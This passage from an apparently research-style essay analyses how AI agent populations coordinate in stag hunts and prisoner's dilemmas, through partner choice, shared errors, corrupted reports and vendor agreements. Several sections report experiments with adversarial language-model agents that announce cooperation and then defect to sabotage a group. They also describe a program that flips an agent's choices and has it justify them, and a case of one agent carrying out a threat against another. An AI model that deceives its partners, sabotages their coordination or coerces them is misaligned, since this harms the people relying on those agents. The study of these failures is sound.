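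Most agents learned to defect in the first round and stay with their partner anyway. In later rounds they mostly cooperated, either unconditionally or by playing tit-for-tat, and many left partners who defected. Cooperation reached about 75% after five million episodes. Random matching again led to defection.

Russell and colleagues call the initial defection a hazing period. It deters exploitation because an agent that loses its partner has to go through it again. An agent that exploits an established partner earns 5, then 1 in its first round with a new partner. It would have earned the same total of 6 by cooperating for two rounds, so one round of hazing is just enough to cancel the gain.

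Hazing also limits how much agents can cooperate. Late in training, about a quarter of them were still changing partners after each round. If nearly all first meetings involve defection, those meetings alone could account for most of the missing cooperation.

A longer hazing period should deter exploiters more, since they would earn 7 over three rounds instead of 9. But when Russell and colleagues let agents learn a separate policy for the second round as well, most defected in both of the first two rounds. Cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. The researchers think the extra strategies and frequent switching made it harder for the agents to tell which behaviour would earn more in the long run.

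Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a stag hunt. In the running game, two strangers who began with hare would each lose only 1 compared with playing stag immediately. They would then have the different problem of switching to stag together, because an agent that switched before its partner would get 1 for that round.

### Rewiring in a stag hunt

*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) studies learned partner choice in both games. It places 1,000 agents on a network, each with about 30 neighbours, and applies two kinds of update at random.

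1. In a link update, two neighbours saw each other's action, and either could cut the link. If one did, the program picked one of the two and linked it to a random agent, which couldn't refuse.
2. In an action update, an agent compared its total payoff with a neighbour's and was more likely to copy the neighbour's action if the neighbour had earned more.

The agents used Q-learning to learn when to cut links, but their actions in the game spread only by imitation. This imitation was very noisy. An agent had about a 54% chance of copying a neighbour that had earned 30 more than it had, compared with 50% for a neighbour that had earned the same.

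The stag hunts that Leung and colleagues examined most closely had eight link updates for every action update. The whole population ended up playing stag, the cooperative action, and most agents learned Out-for-Tat. In these games, however, an agent loses the same amount if it switches away from either convention on its own, so neither action is risk-dominant.

Leung and colleagues' wider map of games includes stag hunts in which hare is risk-dominant. In all of them, two stag players get 1 each and two hare players get 0, while the payoffs in a mismatch vary. For example, if the hare player gets 1/3 and the stag player gets −1, the threshold for stag is 60%, as in the running game. They report that fast enough rewiring can produce full cooperation in every game on the map except those where the best reply is the opposite of the partner's action.

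However, their choice of payoffs makes it easier to leave a hare player, because a link between two hare players is worth 0, the same as no link. To match this in the running game, we would have to charge 4 for every link, and the one-sided models of link choice already favour stag with that charge.

With free links, the first stag players in the running game might not learn Out-for-Tat. A stag player earns 1 from a hare partner. If it cuts the link, it has a one-half chance of being the agent that gets a new partner. If a share x of the population plays stag, that partner is worth 1 + 4x on average, so cutting the link yields an average of (1 + 4x)/2 in the next step. This is more than 1 only if x is over 25%. Leung and colleagues' agents learn only from the immediate payoff, so below that share they would learn to keep their hare partners.

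Cooperation was harder to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma. In its most difficult version, more than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat in the first fifth of the simulation, but cooperation still collapsed when rewiring was too slow compared with imitation. Once nearly everyone defected, agents that left one defector usually ended up with another, so some went back to always staying. Leung and colleagues call this loyalty, although a simpler explanation is that these agents had no better partners available.

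Cooperation also needed faster rewiring when agents had more neighbours, because cooperators then had more links to cut. Copying successful neighbours too eagerly reduced cooperation, since defectors earn more at first. Imposing Out-for-Tat didn't always help either. With very fast rewiring, it left isolated pairs of defectors who had no other neighbour to copy and couldn't cut their last link.

### Language models that keep or drop links

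In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) let eight language-model agents change their links to one another over 16 rounds. Each agent started with $1. An agent that cooperated gave up $0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour received $0.10. They call this a "public goods game", but each link works like a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent always keeps more money in a given round by defecting. After each round, the agents considered whether to drop a neighbour or add a new one, based on that agent's last action.

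The results depended heavily on the model. In groups with two agents from each of four small models, Mistral cooperated in 94–100% of cases, depending on the starting network, and Phi3 in 28–37%. In groups of only Gemma3 agents, cooperation ranged from 19% to 76%. Cooperative groups tended to add links, while Gemma3 groups lost them.

Agents also cooperated at different rates depending on their instructions, from 65% of the time with neutral instructions to 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's. The 89% figure is surprising because defection pays more in each round. The agents may have expected neighbours to drop defectors, or they may have misjudged their incentives.

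The study had no comparison with fixed links, so we can't tell how much partner choice contributed to cooperation. We also can't tell how much the structure of the starting network mattered. Cooperation was highest overall on random networks, and Fardnia and colleagues attribute this to their random structure. But in the mixed groups, agents on the random network started with 2.5 neighbours on average, compared with 6.25 on the network with the least cooperation. A lone cooperator among defectors would have run out of money after about eight rounds on the random network and about three on the other, and the rules would then have forced it to defect.

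### Choosing a partner by its description

Out-for-Tat requires an agent to know what its partner did. An orchestrator that chooses among strangers may have only their descriptions, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier shows how strongly descriptions can affect its choice. The agents in that experiment did not play a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma or any other game. The experiment included 375 choices of a partner and used 477 calls to language models in total, including checks that the personalities worked as intended.

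The experimenters told each host that all six candidates had the same underlying model, capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. Hosts without a personality of their own still strongly preferred some candidates, choosing the conscientious one in 103 of 150 trials, the open-minded one in 33 and the anxious but vigilant one in 14. They never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced candidates. For creative tasks, they picked the open-minded candidate every time.

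These preferences partly explain why hosts with personalities rarely chose their own kind. An extraverted host that wants a conscientious partner for planning will choose one unlike itself, even if it doesn't care about the difference. But even conscientious hosts chose their own kind only 29% of the time, compared with 69% for hosts without a personality. They often picked the vigilant or the open-minded candidate instead, usually explaining that this partner would add something they lacked.

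So a model of AI agents shouldn't assume a positive assortativity r just because people often prefer others like themselves. These results don't imply a negative r for protocols either, because a conscientious agent can work with an open-minded one while both use the compact protocol. If personality and protocol are unrelated, choosing partners by personality doesn't change the 60% threshold, just as matching by vendor doesn't change it when both vendors' agents have the same mix of actions. r is positive only if agents look at the protocol itself and give it more weight than the rest of the description.

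The strong preference for a few candidates could also make the network look like a star, with most orchestrators choosing the same few partners. A change of protocol by those partners could then spread to everyone else. Wang and colleagues warn that a few sentences in a profile could direct traffic in a marketplace regardless of quality. However, their hosts never found out how well a partner performed, and all of them ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Hosts that learned from results might rely less on descriptions.

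### When a controller pairs similar agents

In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026), the experimenters' controller, rather than the agents, decided who met whom, and it changed the links between agents in response to their behaviour. Ten agents repeatedly named one of ten made-up labels and tried to match their partner. All labels were equally good, so no equilibrium was better or safer than another, and the agents had no option to defect.

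The controller could read each agent's probability of naming each label. Under one rule, it paired agents only if these probabilities had been similar in the previous round. The table shows how often all ten agents named the same label in the last of 200 rounds. It covers groups drawn from four small models whose agents could remember earlier meetings.

| How the controller formed pairs | Runs that ended in agreement |
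| --- | --- |
| Similar agents only | 21 of 126 |
| The same participants, with random partners | 31 of 126 |
| The same number of pairs, with random participants | 78 of 126 |
| All ten agents, in the most similar pairs | 0 of 18 |
| Pairs from different groups first, then random pairs | 14 of 18 |

Pairing similar agents kept groups with different labels apart and left some agents without a partner for long periods. The separation alone was enough to prevent agreement. In the fourth row, every agent had a partner in every round, and the groups still did not agree.

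In the assortative models, an agent knows how well it would do after switching, so hare players can respond to the success of stag players they never meet. Saab and Abdallah's agents, by contrast, saw only their own past meetings. In a stag hunt, a controller like theirs might protect a group of stag players, but it could also prevent hare players from finding out that stag works.

More contact didn't always help either. In one mixed population, agents running the model Yi had about a thousand opportunities under each of three pairing rules to adopt a label they had seen from another model, and did so only 1.5–3.0% of the time. Yi agents coordinated well among themselves, so the difficulty came from the combination of models. So letting agents from different vendors choose each other doesn't guarantee that a better protocol will spread between them.

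### People choosing partners in a stag hunt

No published study seems to have let language models choose their partners in a stag hunt. The closest experiments use fixed groups. In the study by Ilami and Heydari, the hunt needed all ten agents to succeed, so excluding even one would have made it fail. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents each announced a single word before choosing an action, but couldn't leave the group. Each got 10 if all four chose stag. Otherwise, stag players got nothing and hare players got 3. If the other three choose independently, stag is the better choice only when each is more than about 67% likely to choose it.

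Researchers have run the missing experiment with people. People who can't choose their partners don't reliably play stag. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments on two-player stag hunts with data from a new one. People played stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for them to do so.

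Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2021), in *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem*, tested the effect of partner choice. They divided 108 people into groups of six, which stayed together for 30 rounds. Each round, each person chose stag or hare and played it with all their partners. Two stag players got 95 points each and two hare players got 75 each. When partners chose differently, the hare player got 90 and the stag player got 5.

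This game favours hare far more strongly than the running game. A player who switches to hare when everyone else plays stag loses 5 points per partner, while one who switches to stag when everyone else plays hare loses 70, so stag is the better choice only if partners play it with probability above 93%. With five partners, a player should choose stag only if they expect all five to choose it.

In nine of the groups, everyone had to play with everyone else. In the other nine, players also proposed whom to play with, and two people played only if both agreed. A pair that didn't play got nothing. The table shows the outcomes for pairs over all 30 rounds.

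| Outcome | Imposed partners | Free choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both play stag | 33% | 72% |
| Both play hare | 54% | 12% |
| Mismatch | 13% | 9% |
| No game | not possible | 7% |

In the first round, the share of stag pairs didn't differ significantly between imposed partners (33%) and free choice (41%). The difference grew as people gained experience. It was statistically significant overall, but its exact size is uncertain because each treatment had only nine groups.

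Stag players refused to play in 23% of cases when the other person had just played hare, but almost never when the other person had played stag. Hare players refused hardly anyone. Once a pair had stopped playing, stag players proposed to resume in 72% of cases if the other person had played stag in the meantime, but in only 15% if that person had played hare. Riedl and colleagues report that excluded people changed their behaviour and were then let back in. By the end, refusals had almost disappeared and most pairs were playing stag.

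The short-sighted agents in the link models would instead accept everyone, because even a stag player gets 5 points from a hare partner and nothing from a refusal. Jackson and Watts's model therefore predicts that all agents link to each other and play hare.

But refusal can be worthwhile for a player who thinks ahead. It lowers the stag player's payoff by 5 points and the hare player's by 90. If the hare player responds by switching to stag, the stag player gets 95 instead of 5 in the next round. Refusing therefore raises the stag player's expected total over the two rounds if it raises the chance of a switch by more than about 6 percentage points. In the running game, a refusal lowers the stag player's payoff by 1 and the hare player's by 3, and it would have to raise the chance of a switch by more than 25 percentage points to have the same effect.

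AI agents might learn to refuse partners for the same reason, but only if they take later rounds into account. The agents that Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini trained on stag hunts learned from immediate payoffs alone, so they couldn't learn that refusing a partner might change its behaviour later. Leung and Turrini's agents in the prisoner's dilemma could have learned this, because they counted all later rewards in an episode.

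Exclusion also worked in a weakest-link game, where the lowest effort in a player's neighbourhood affects everyone in it. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel found that high performers excluded low performers in early rounds, and that the low performers then learned to become high performers.

*Highly flexible neighborhood promotes efficient coordination* (2020) reports another experiment, in which letting people choose their partners improved coordination because those who made a high effort could find one another. In star-shaped networks, this choice also made the central player less important and less able to help the others coordinate, which offset part of the benefit. An orchestrator that helps its workers adopt a common protocol could lose influence in the same way if the workers start choosing their own partners.

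## When the long-run prediction does not apply

Stochastic stability describes what a population does over unlimited time if its errors are rare, independent and accidental. A real population of AI agents may not run long enough, and its errors may not be independent or accidental.

### How long a convention lasts

The table shows how many revisions a randomly matched population makes, on average, before enough errors coincide to end its convention. One agent revises at a time, and 10% of revisions are errors.

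| Agents | Revisions to leave all stag | Revisions to leave all hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 570 | 40,000 |
| 51 | 270 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 101 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10³⁴ |

Each additional agent makes the all-stag state last almost 40% longer and the all-hare state last more than twice as long. If 101 agents made a thousand revisions a second between them, they would take nearly 70,000 years to leave the all-stag state. Theory predicts that they will play hare nearly all the time in the long run, but if their operator starts them at stag, they will play stag for any period that matters in practice.

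Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, point out that such waits limit the practical relevance of stochastic stability when noise is low or the population is large. They also describe an alternative, ensemble stability, which keeps the noise at a fixed low level and lets the population grow without limit. The two concepts can select different conventions, but in the running game with uniform errors both select all hare. The odds of all stag against all hare are about ε / (1 − ε) raised to a fifth of the population size, which goes to zero as the noise vanishes or the population grows. But a larger population also takes longer to reach the selected convention, so ensemble stability doesn't solve the problem of waiting.

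*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) shows that how long play takes to reach the long-run prediction depends on who meets whom. In large populations with uniform matching, history largely determines play. When agents interact with only a few neighbours, the risk-dominant convention is more likely to emerge within a relevant time.

Local interaction can make the move to hare much faster without making it any easier to return to stag. In a ring of 101 agents, each agent plays only with its two neighbours, so it prefers stag only if both of them play stag. If everyone is playing stag and one agent plays hare by mistake, hare becomes the best response for both its neighbours. About two times in three, one of them revises before the mistaken agent does and switches to hare. Two neighbours who both play hare never have a reason to switch back, so hare spreads around the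 ring, typically within a few thousand revisions. Returning to stag would take at least 51 errors, because every pair of neighbours would need at least one.

The speed also depends on the shape of the network. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* (2009) measures speed as the time a population needs to have at least a 63% chance of having reached a given convention, even from the worst starting point.

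Partner choice can shorten the time a population takes to reach stag. When each agent can open ten free links on its own, eight stag players are enough to attract everyone else. If 101 agents start out playing hare and the error rate is 10%, about ten of them play stag by mistake at any moment, so the population leaves hare almost immediately. Even at an error rate of 1%, the wait is only about a million revisions.

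### Errors that add up one at a time

Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability, and the Speed of Step-by-Step Evolution*, showed that a population also changes faster when it can move in small steps between temporarily stable states, so that the errors it needs don't all have to occur at once.

Links that need mutual consent allow such steps. Two stag players who drop their hare partners can form a lasting pair, which others join later. Jackson and Watts compare this with a fixed network in which everyone is linked. In the running game, moving away from everyone playing hare takes 60 simultaneous errors on the fixed network. With mutual links that cost between 1 and 4, it takes 100 errors, but after the first two, they can happen one at a time. Jackson and Watts conclude that link choice speeds up change if the fixed network requires many simultaneous errors,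 and slows it down if it requires few.

In the running game, though, the small steps hardly matter, because the first pair almost never drops all its hare partners in time.

Before the long run, the outcome can depend on whether agents change partners or actions faster. Szabó and Fáth describe work by Skyrms and Pemantle (2000) in which agents learned from their payoffs whom to meet. When these agents played stag hunts, they tended to coordinate on hare if they changed actions faster than partners, and stag became more likely if they changed partners faster. In between, the population typically split into separate clusters of stag and hare players.

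### When copies err together

Copies of one model, like agents that share a prompt, can all make the same mistake at once. How much this matters depends on how many agents each vendor supplies.

Suppose three vendors supply 45, 30 and 26 of the 101 agents, and partners are random. It takes 40 errors to move the population away from all stag, so a shared error by the largest vendor's agents is enough. The other agents then have only 55 stag players among their 100 possible partners, so they switch to hare. The mistaken agents have 56, which is also too few for them to switch back. Moving the population away from all hare takes 60 errors, so two vendors have to err together. One of them must be the largest, because the other two have only 56 agents between them.

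If each vendor has a 1% chance of a shared error in any period, independently of the others, the stag convention lasts about 100 periods and the hare convention about 5,000, so the population spends about 2% of its time at stag. If all 101 agents instead erred independently at the same rate, the odds of stag against hare would be about one in 10⁴⁰. Shared errors make both conventions much less durable, so the population's starting point soon stops mattering.

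The sizes of the vendors matter too. If they supplied 39, 32 and 30 agents, no single vendor could end either convention, but any two could end both, and the population would spend half its time at each. If one vendor supplied 61 agents, it could end either convention alone, and the split would again be about even. Shared errors favour hare most clearly when the largest vendor has between 40% and 60% of the agents. (All this assumes that a shared error is as likely at stag as at hare. A difference in error rates could change the result, as it can for independent errors.)

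Partner choice protects stag here as well. When each agent has ten free one-sided links, eight errors are enough to move the population out of all hare. Each of the three original vendors has more than eight agents, so a shared error by any one of them is sufficient. Leaving all stag takes 93 errors, which would require all three vendors to err in the same period. If each vendor has an independent 1% chance of a shared error per period, this happens on average once in a million periods.

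The evidence from stag hunts on how often copies of a model err together is indirect. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, one agent in each group announced stag and then played hare. After seeing this, Mixtral switched to hare for the rest of the game in all 45 trials across three line-ups of models, and DeepSeek did so in all 34 of its trials. Qwen did so in only 11 of 44. If copies of Mixtral react this consistently, they would probably change their play together after observing the same event. But the experimenters put only one copy of each model in a group and used settings that made responses nearly deterministic.

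*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of copies with mixed groups in another stag hunt. In the first round, 60% of the groups of copies and 67% of the mixed groups succeeded. By the fourth round, both success rates were 70%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and there were few matched groups. Neither experiment measured how often copies make the same mistake in the same round, which is the figure required for the vendor example.

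### Agents that aim to make coordination fail

An agent's announcement that it will play stag is believable only if the agent pursues its own payoff. It is not believable if hackers control the agent or its owner wants others to fail.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* tested such agents in the stag hunt described earlier, with 20 trials of five rounds for each condition. Stag pays 10 if all four agents choose it and nothing otherwise, hare pays 3, and the threshold is about 67%. In the main line-up without an adversary, all four agents chose stag in 77% of rounds.

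A single adversary that always played hare reduced this to zero, but the rules guaranteed that. The other three agents' choices are more informative. They chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. After the first round, an agent that expected the adversary to continue could only lose by playing stag. Models that mostly switched to hare permanently earned 2.42 per round, and the others earned 0.45.

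An adversary that played hare only half the time was harder to respond to. Stag was still worth playing only if each of the other two honest agents played it with probability above 77%. The honest agents played stag 97% of the time in the first round, but only 62% in the second and 48% in the fifth, so it was soon no longer worth playing. The group succeeded in 12% of rounds.

These agents could see which member had let them down, but they couldn't replace it. In a game between pairs, each stag player could drop the adversary and keep its other partners. With random matching, it couldn't drop the adversary, and permanent hare players would make all stag easier to leave. Ten of them among 101 agents would lower the number of errors needed to leave all stag from 40 to 30, while leaving all hare would still take 60.

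In another condition, which had no adversary, the experimenters limited which announcements each agent could see. Agents on a ring, who could see only their neighbours' messages, all chose stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this limit and in every round when it didn't. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* attributes the difference to agents' reasoning about what they couldn't see.

However, the prompt that disclosed the limit also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and a question about whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompt left out the number of players. Even when agents could see every message, the success rate was 70% with the first kind of prompt and 100% with the second. So the wording accounts for at least some of the effect, and we can't tell from this experiment how much comes from knowing about the limit itself.

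### Corrupted reports

Honest agents can also fail to coordinate because they receive false information about each other. Imagine that a faulty registry reverses a fraction m of all reports about what agents played, and agents respond to the reports as if they were accurate. If the true share of stag players is x, the reported share is m + (1 − 2m)x. Stag looks better only if this is above 0.6, which requires

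x > (0.6 − m) / (1 − 2m).

With 20% of reports reversed, the threshold rises from 60% to 67%, and with 30% it rises to 75%. At a threshold of 75%, it would take 75 errors for the population to leave all hare but only 25 to leave all stag. If more than 40% of reports are reversed, stag can't last, because even a population in which everyone plays stag appears to have too many hare players. The registry reverses both kinds of report equally often, but this hurts stag more because stag needs a clear majority. Agents that knew the reversal rate could correct for it.

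Liu and colleagues studied corruption with language models, though their program reversed actions as well as reports. Groups of copies of one model played for up to four rounds. The agents chose in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier agents' reports. If enough agents played stag, stag players got 4. Otherwise, they got nothing. Hare players always got 2. For each corrupted agent, the program recorded the original choice, replaced it with the opposite action, and had the model write a justification for the replacement. The other agents didn't know which agents were corrupted.

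The table shows the results for groups of five in which three had to play stag.

| Corrupted agents | Groups that succeeded after the reversals | Groups that would have succeeded on the original choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 12.3% | 77.8% |

Most of the collapse therefore came directly from the program's reversals. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of those choices, the hunt fails however well the agents coordinate. The right-hand column doesn't show what would happen without corruption, because the agents had already seen reversed reports when they chose. The experiment also had no matched condition without corrupted agents.

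The agents did respond to the reports. Going from no stag reports to only stag reports was associated with a rise of about 50 percentage points in the probability that an honest agent chose stag. A simple rule (play stag when the observed share of stag reports is above the threshold implied by the payoffs) predicted 83% of honest agents' choices, but only 62% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Even so, the agents may have been too willing to play stag. Honest agents earned an average of 1.70 per round when three of the five agents were corrupted and 1.44 when four were, but they would have earned 2 by always playing hare. This may be partly because they were prompted to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. Stag was also fairly safe in this version of the game. By the binomial calculation, it has the higher expected payoff if each other agent plays it with probability above about 39%, so the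 result doesn't show how agents would respond to false reports when hare is risk-dominant.

Separating the effect of false reports from that of reversed actions would require an experiment that corrupts the reports agents read but carries out the actions they choose. Liu and colleagues leave this experiment for future work.

### Switching together

Agents can also leave a convention on purpose. In the models of noisy learning, a simultaneous switch from hare to stag by two players counts as two unlikely mistakes, even if both gain from it. Newton (2008), in *Coalitional stochastic stability*, argues that such joint moves should be more likely than mistakes that harm the agent making them.

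Newton's model adds joint moves to Young's process. Occasionally, a group of players changes actions together, provided that the change doesn't immediately lower any member's payoff. Moves by small groups are much more likely than moves by large ones, and harmful individual errors are the least likely. In a two-player game with two actions and two strict equilibria, the long-run outcome is then the equilibrium that is better for both players, or the risk-dominant one if neither is better for both. The running example ends at stag, because a pair gains by moving from hare to stag together and never gains by moving back.

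Joint moves don't have to be infinitely more likely than errors for this to work. Suppose an individual error has probability ε and a joint move has probability ε^λ. If agents look at a sample of ten past plays, leaving stag takes four errors and leaving hare takes six joint moves, so stag is harder to leave if 6λ < 4, or λ < 2/3. Newton's general condition gives the same cut-off, and stag is also selected at λ = 2/3 when samples are large. With an error rate of 1%, joint moves would need a probability of at least about 4.6%.

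Newton also expects joint moves to shorten the wait. A group that gains from a joint move can repeat it, while an agent that loses by making a mistake has no reason to do so again. A group can also agree on which action to adopt. If five agents err independently and each picks an action at random, they all pick the same one with probability 1/16 when there are two actions, but only 1/10,000 when there are ten. A population with many possible protocols would therefore rarely find a better one by accident.

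However, Newton's two players always meet each other. In a population, the size of the group that has to agree depends on how agents find partners. The table covers 101 agents who all play hare at first, and it uses Newton's requirement that no member of the group loses.

| How agents find partners | Smallest group that can switch to stag without losing |
| --- | --- |
| Random matching | 76 |
| Up to ten free one-sided links each | 9 |
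| Moving to an empty marketplace, with average payoffs | 2 |

With random matching, members of a smaller group that moves to stag lose at first because they meet too many hare players. A group of 60 to 75 would still succeed if its members accepted this loss until the others followed. Partner choice lets a much smaller group gain immediately, which makes joint moves to stag much easier to arrange.

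Joint moves don't always lead to better outcomes when more than two players are involved. Newton gives an example in which three players start with 4 each. Two of them can change their actions together and get 5 each, which leaves the third with nothing. The third then changes its action too, and everyone ends up with 3. Going back would take an agreement among all three, which is less likely than an agreement between two, so the population settles on the worse outcome.

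### Designers who choose for their agents

Developers often decide which protocols their agents use. Clifton's post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* treats this as a game between developers. Each developer deploys an agent and receives a payoff that depends on how that agent interacts with the other developers' agents. The deployed agents are in equilibrium if no developer would gain by deploying a different one.

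This game can have many equilibria, so it isn't enough to make each agent behave well among its own kind. Clifton describes two teams that train their agents separately until each population behaves in a stable and reasonably fair way. The two populations can still be at different equilibria, and the results may be disastrous when they interact.

For example, suppose each of the same three vendors has trained its agents to use its own compact protocol. The payoffs are those of the running game, and an agent also gets only 1 if its partner uses a different compact protocol. When agents from all three vendors meet at random, even those of the largest vendor earn only 2.76 on average, because only 44 of their 100 possible partners use the same protocol. Every agent would do better with English, so the whole population can return to hare even though each protocol works perfectly within its own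 vendor.

If the agents could choose their partners, each vendor's agents could avoid the mismatch and earn 5 by dealing only with each other. But the mismatch between vendors would remain. The market would split into three, and the agents would lose any benefit of dealing with another vendor's agents.

Clifton suggests that developers could coordinate in advance by building a single agent together, choosing a compatible set of agents, or agreeing only on procedures for the most important interactions. In the running game, the two largest vendors could bring about stag by adopting the same protocol on the same day. With random matching, their 75 agents would initially earn 3.96 instead of 4, and then 5 once the other 26 had followed. An agreement between two companies seems more plausible than 60 simultaneous accidents. Agreeing is harder if the companies prefer different protocols, because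 they have to agree on what is fair as well as on what works.

Agents also need compatible beliefs about each other. If one developer's agent thinks its partner is 70% likely to play stag and the other developer's agent thinks 50%, the first plays stag and the second plays hare. They earn 1 and 3 respectively, even though both know the payoffs. In Clifton's own, more serious example, one agent threatens another because it expects its target to give in, but the target doubts that the threat is real. The first agent then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. Developers could avoid this by agreeing on how their agents form beliefs from information that both agents can see.

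One commenter objected that developers who can coordinate this closely could just make sure the agents know who their partners are. But in the running game, an agent also needs to know what its partner will do.

A single developer can also influence the outcome by fixing its agents' actions. If 20 of the 101 agents always play stag, it takes only 40 errors by the others to move them from hare to stag, the same number as to move them from stag to hare. With more than 20 such agents, stag becomes the long-run convention even under random matching. But the developer may have to wait a very long time for those errors, and until then its agents earn less than 2 per meeting instead of the roughly 3.8 they could earn by playing hare. With 60 committed agents, the others would have reason to play stag even without errors.
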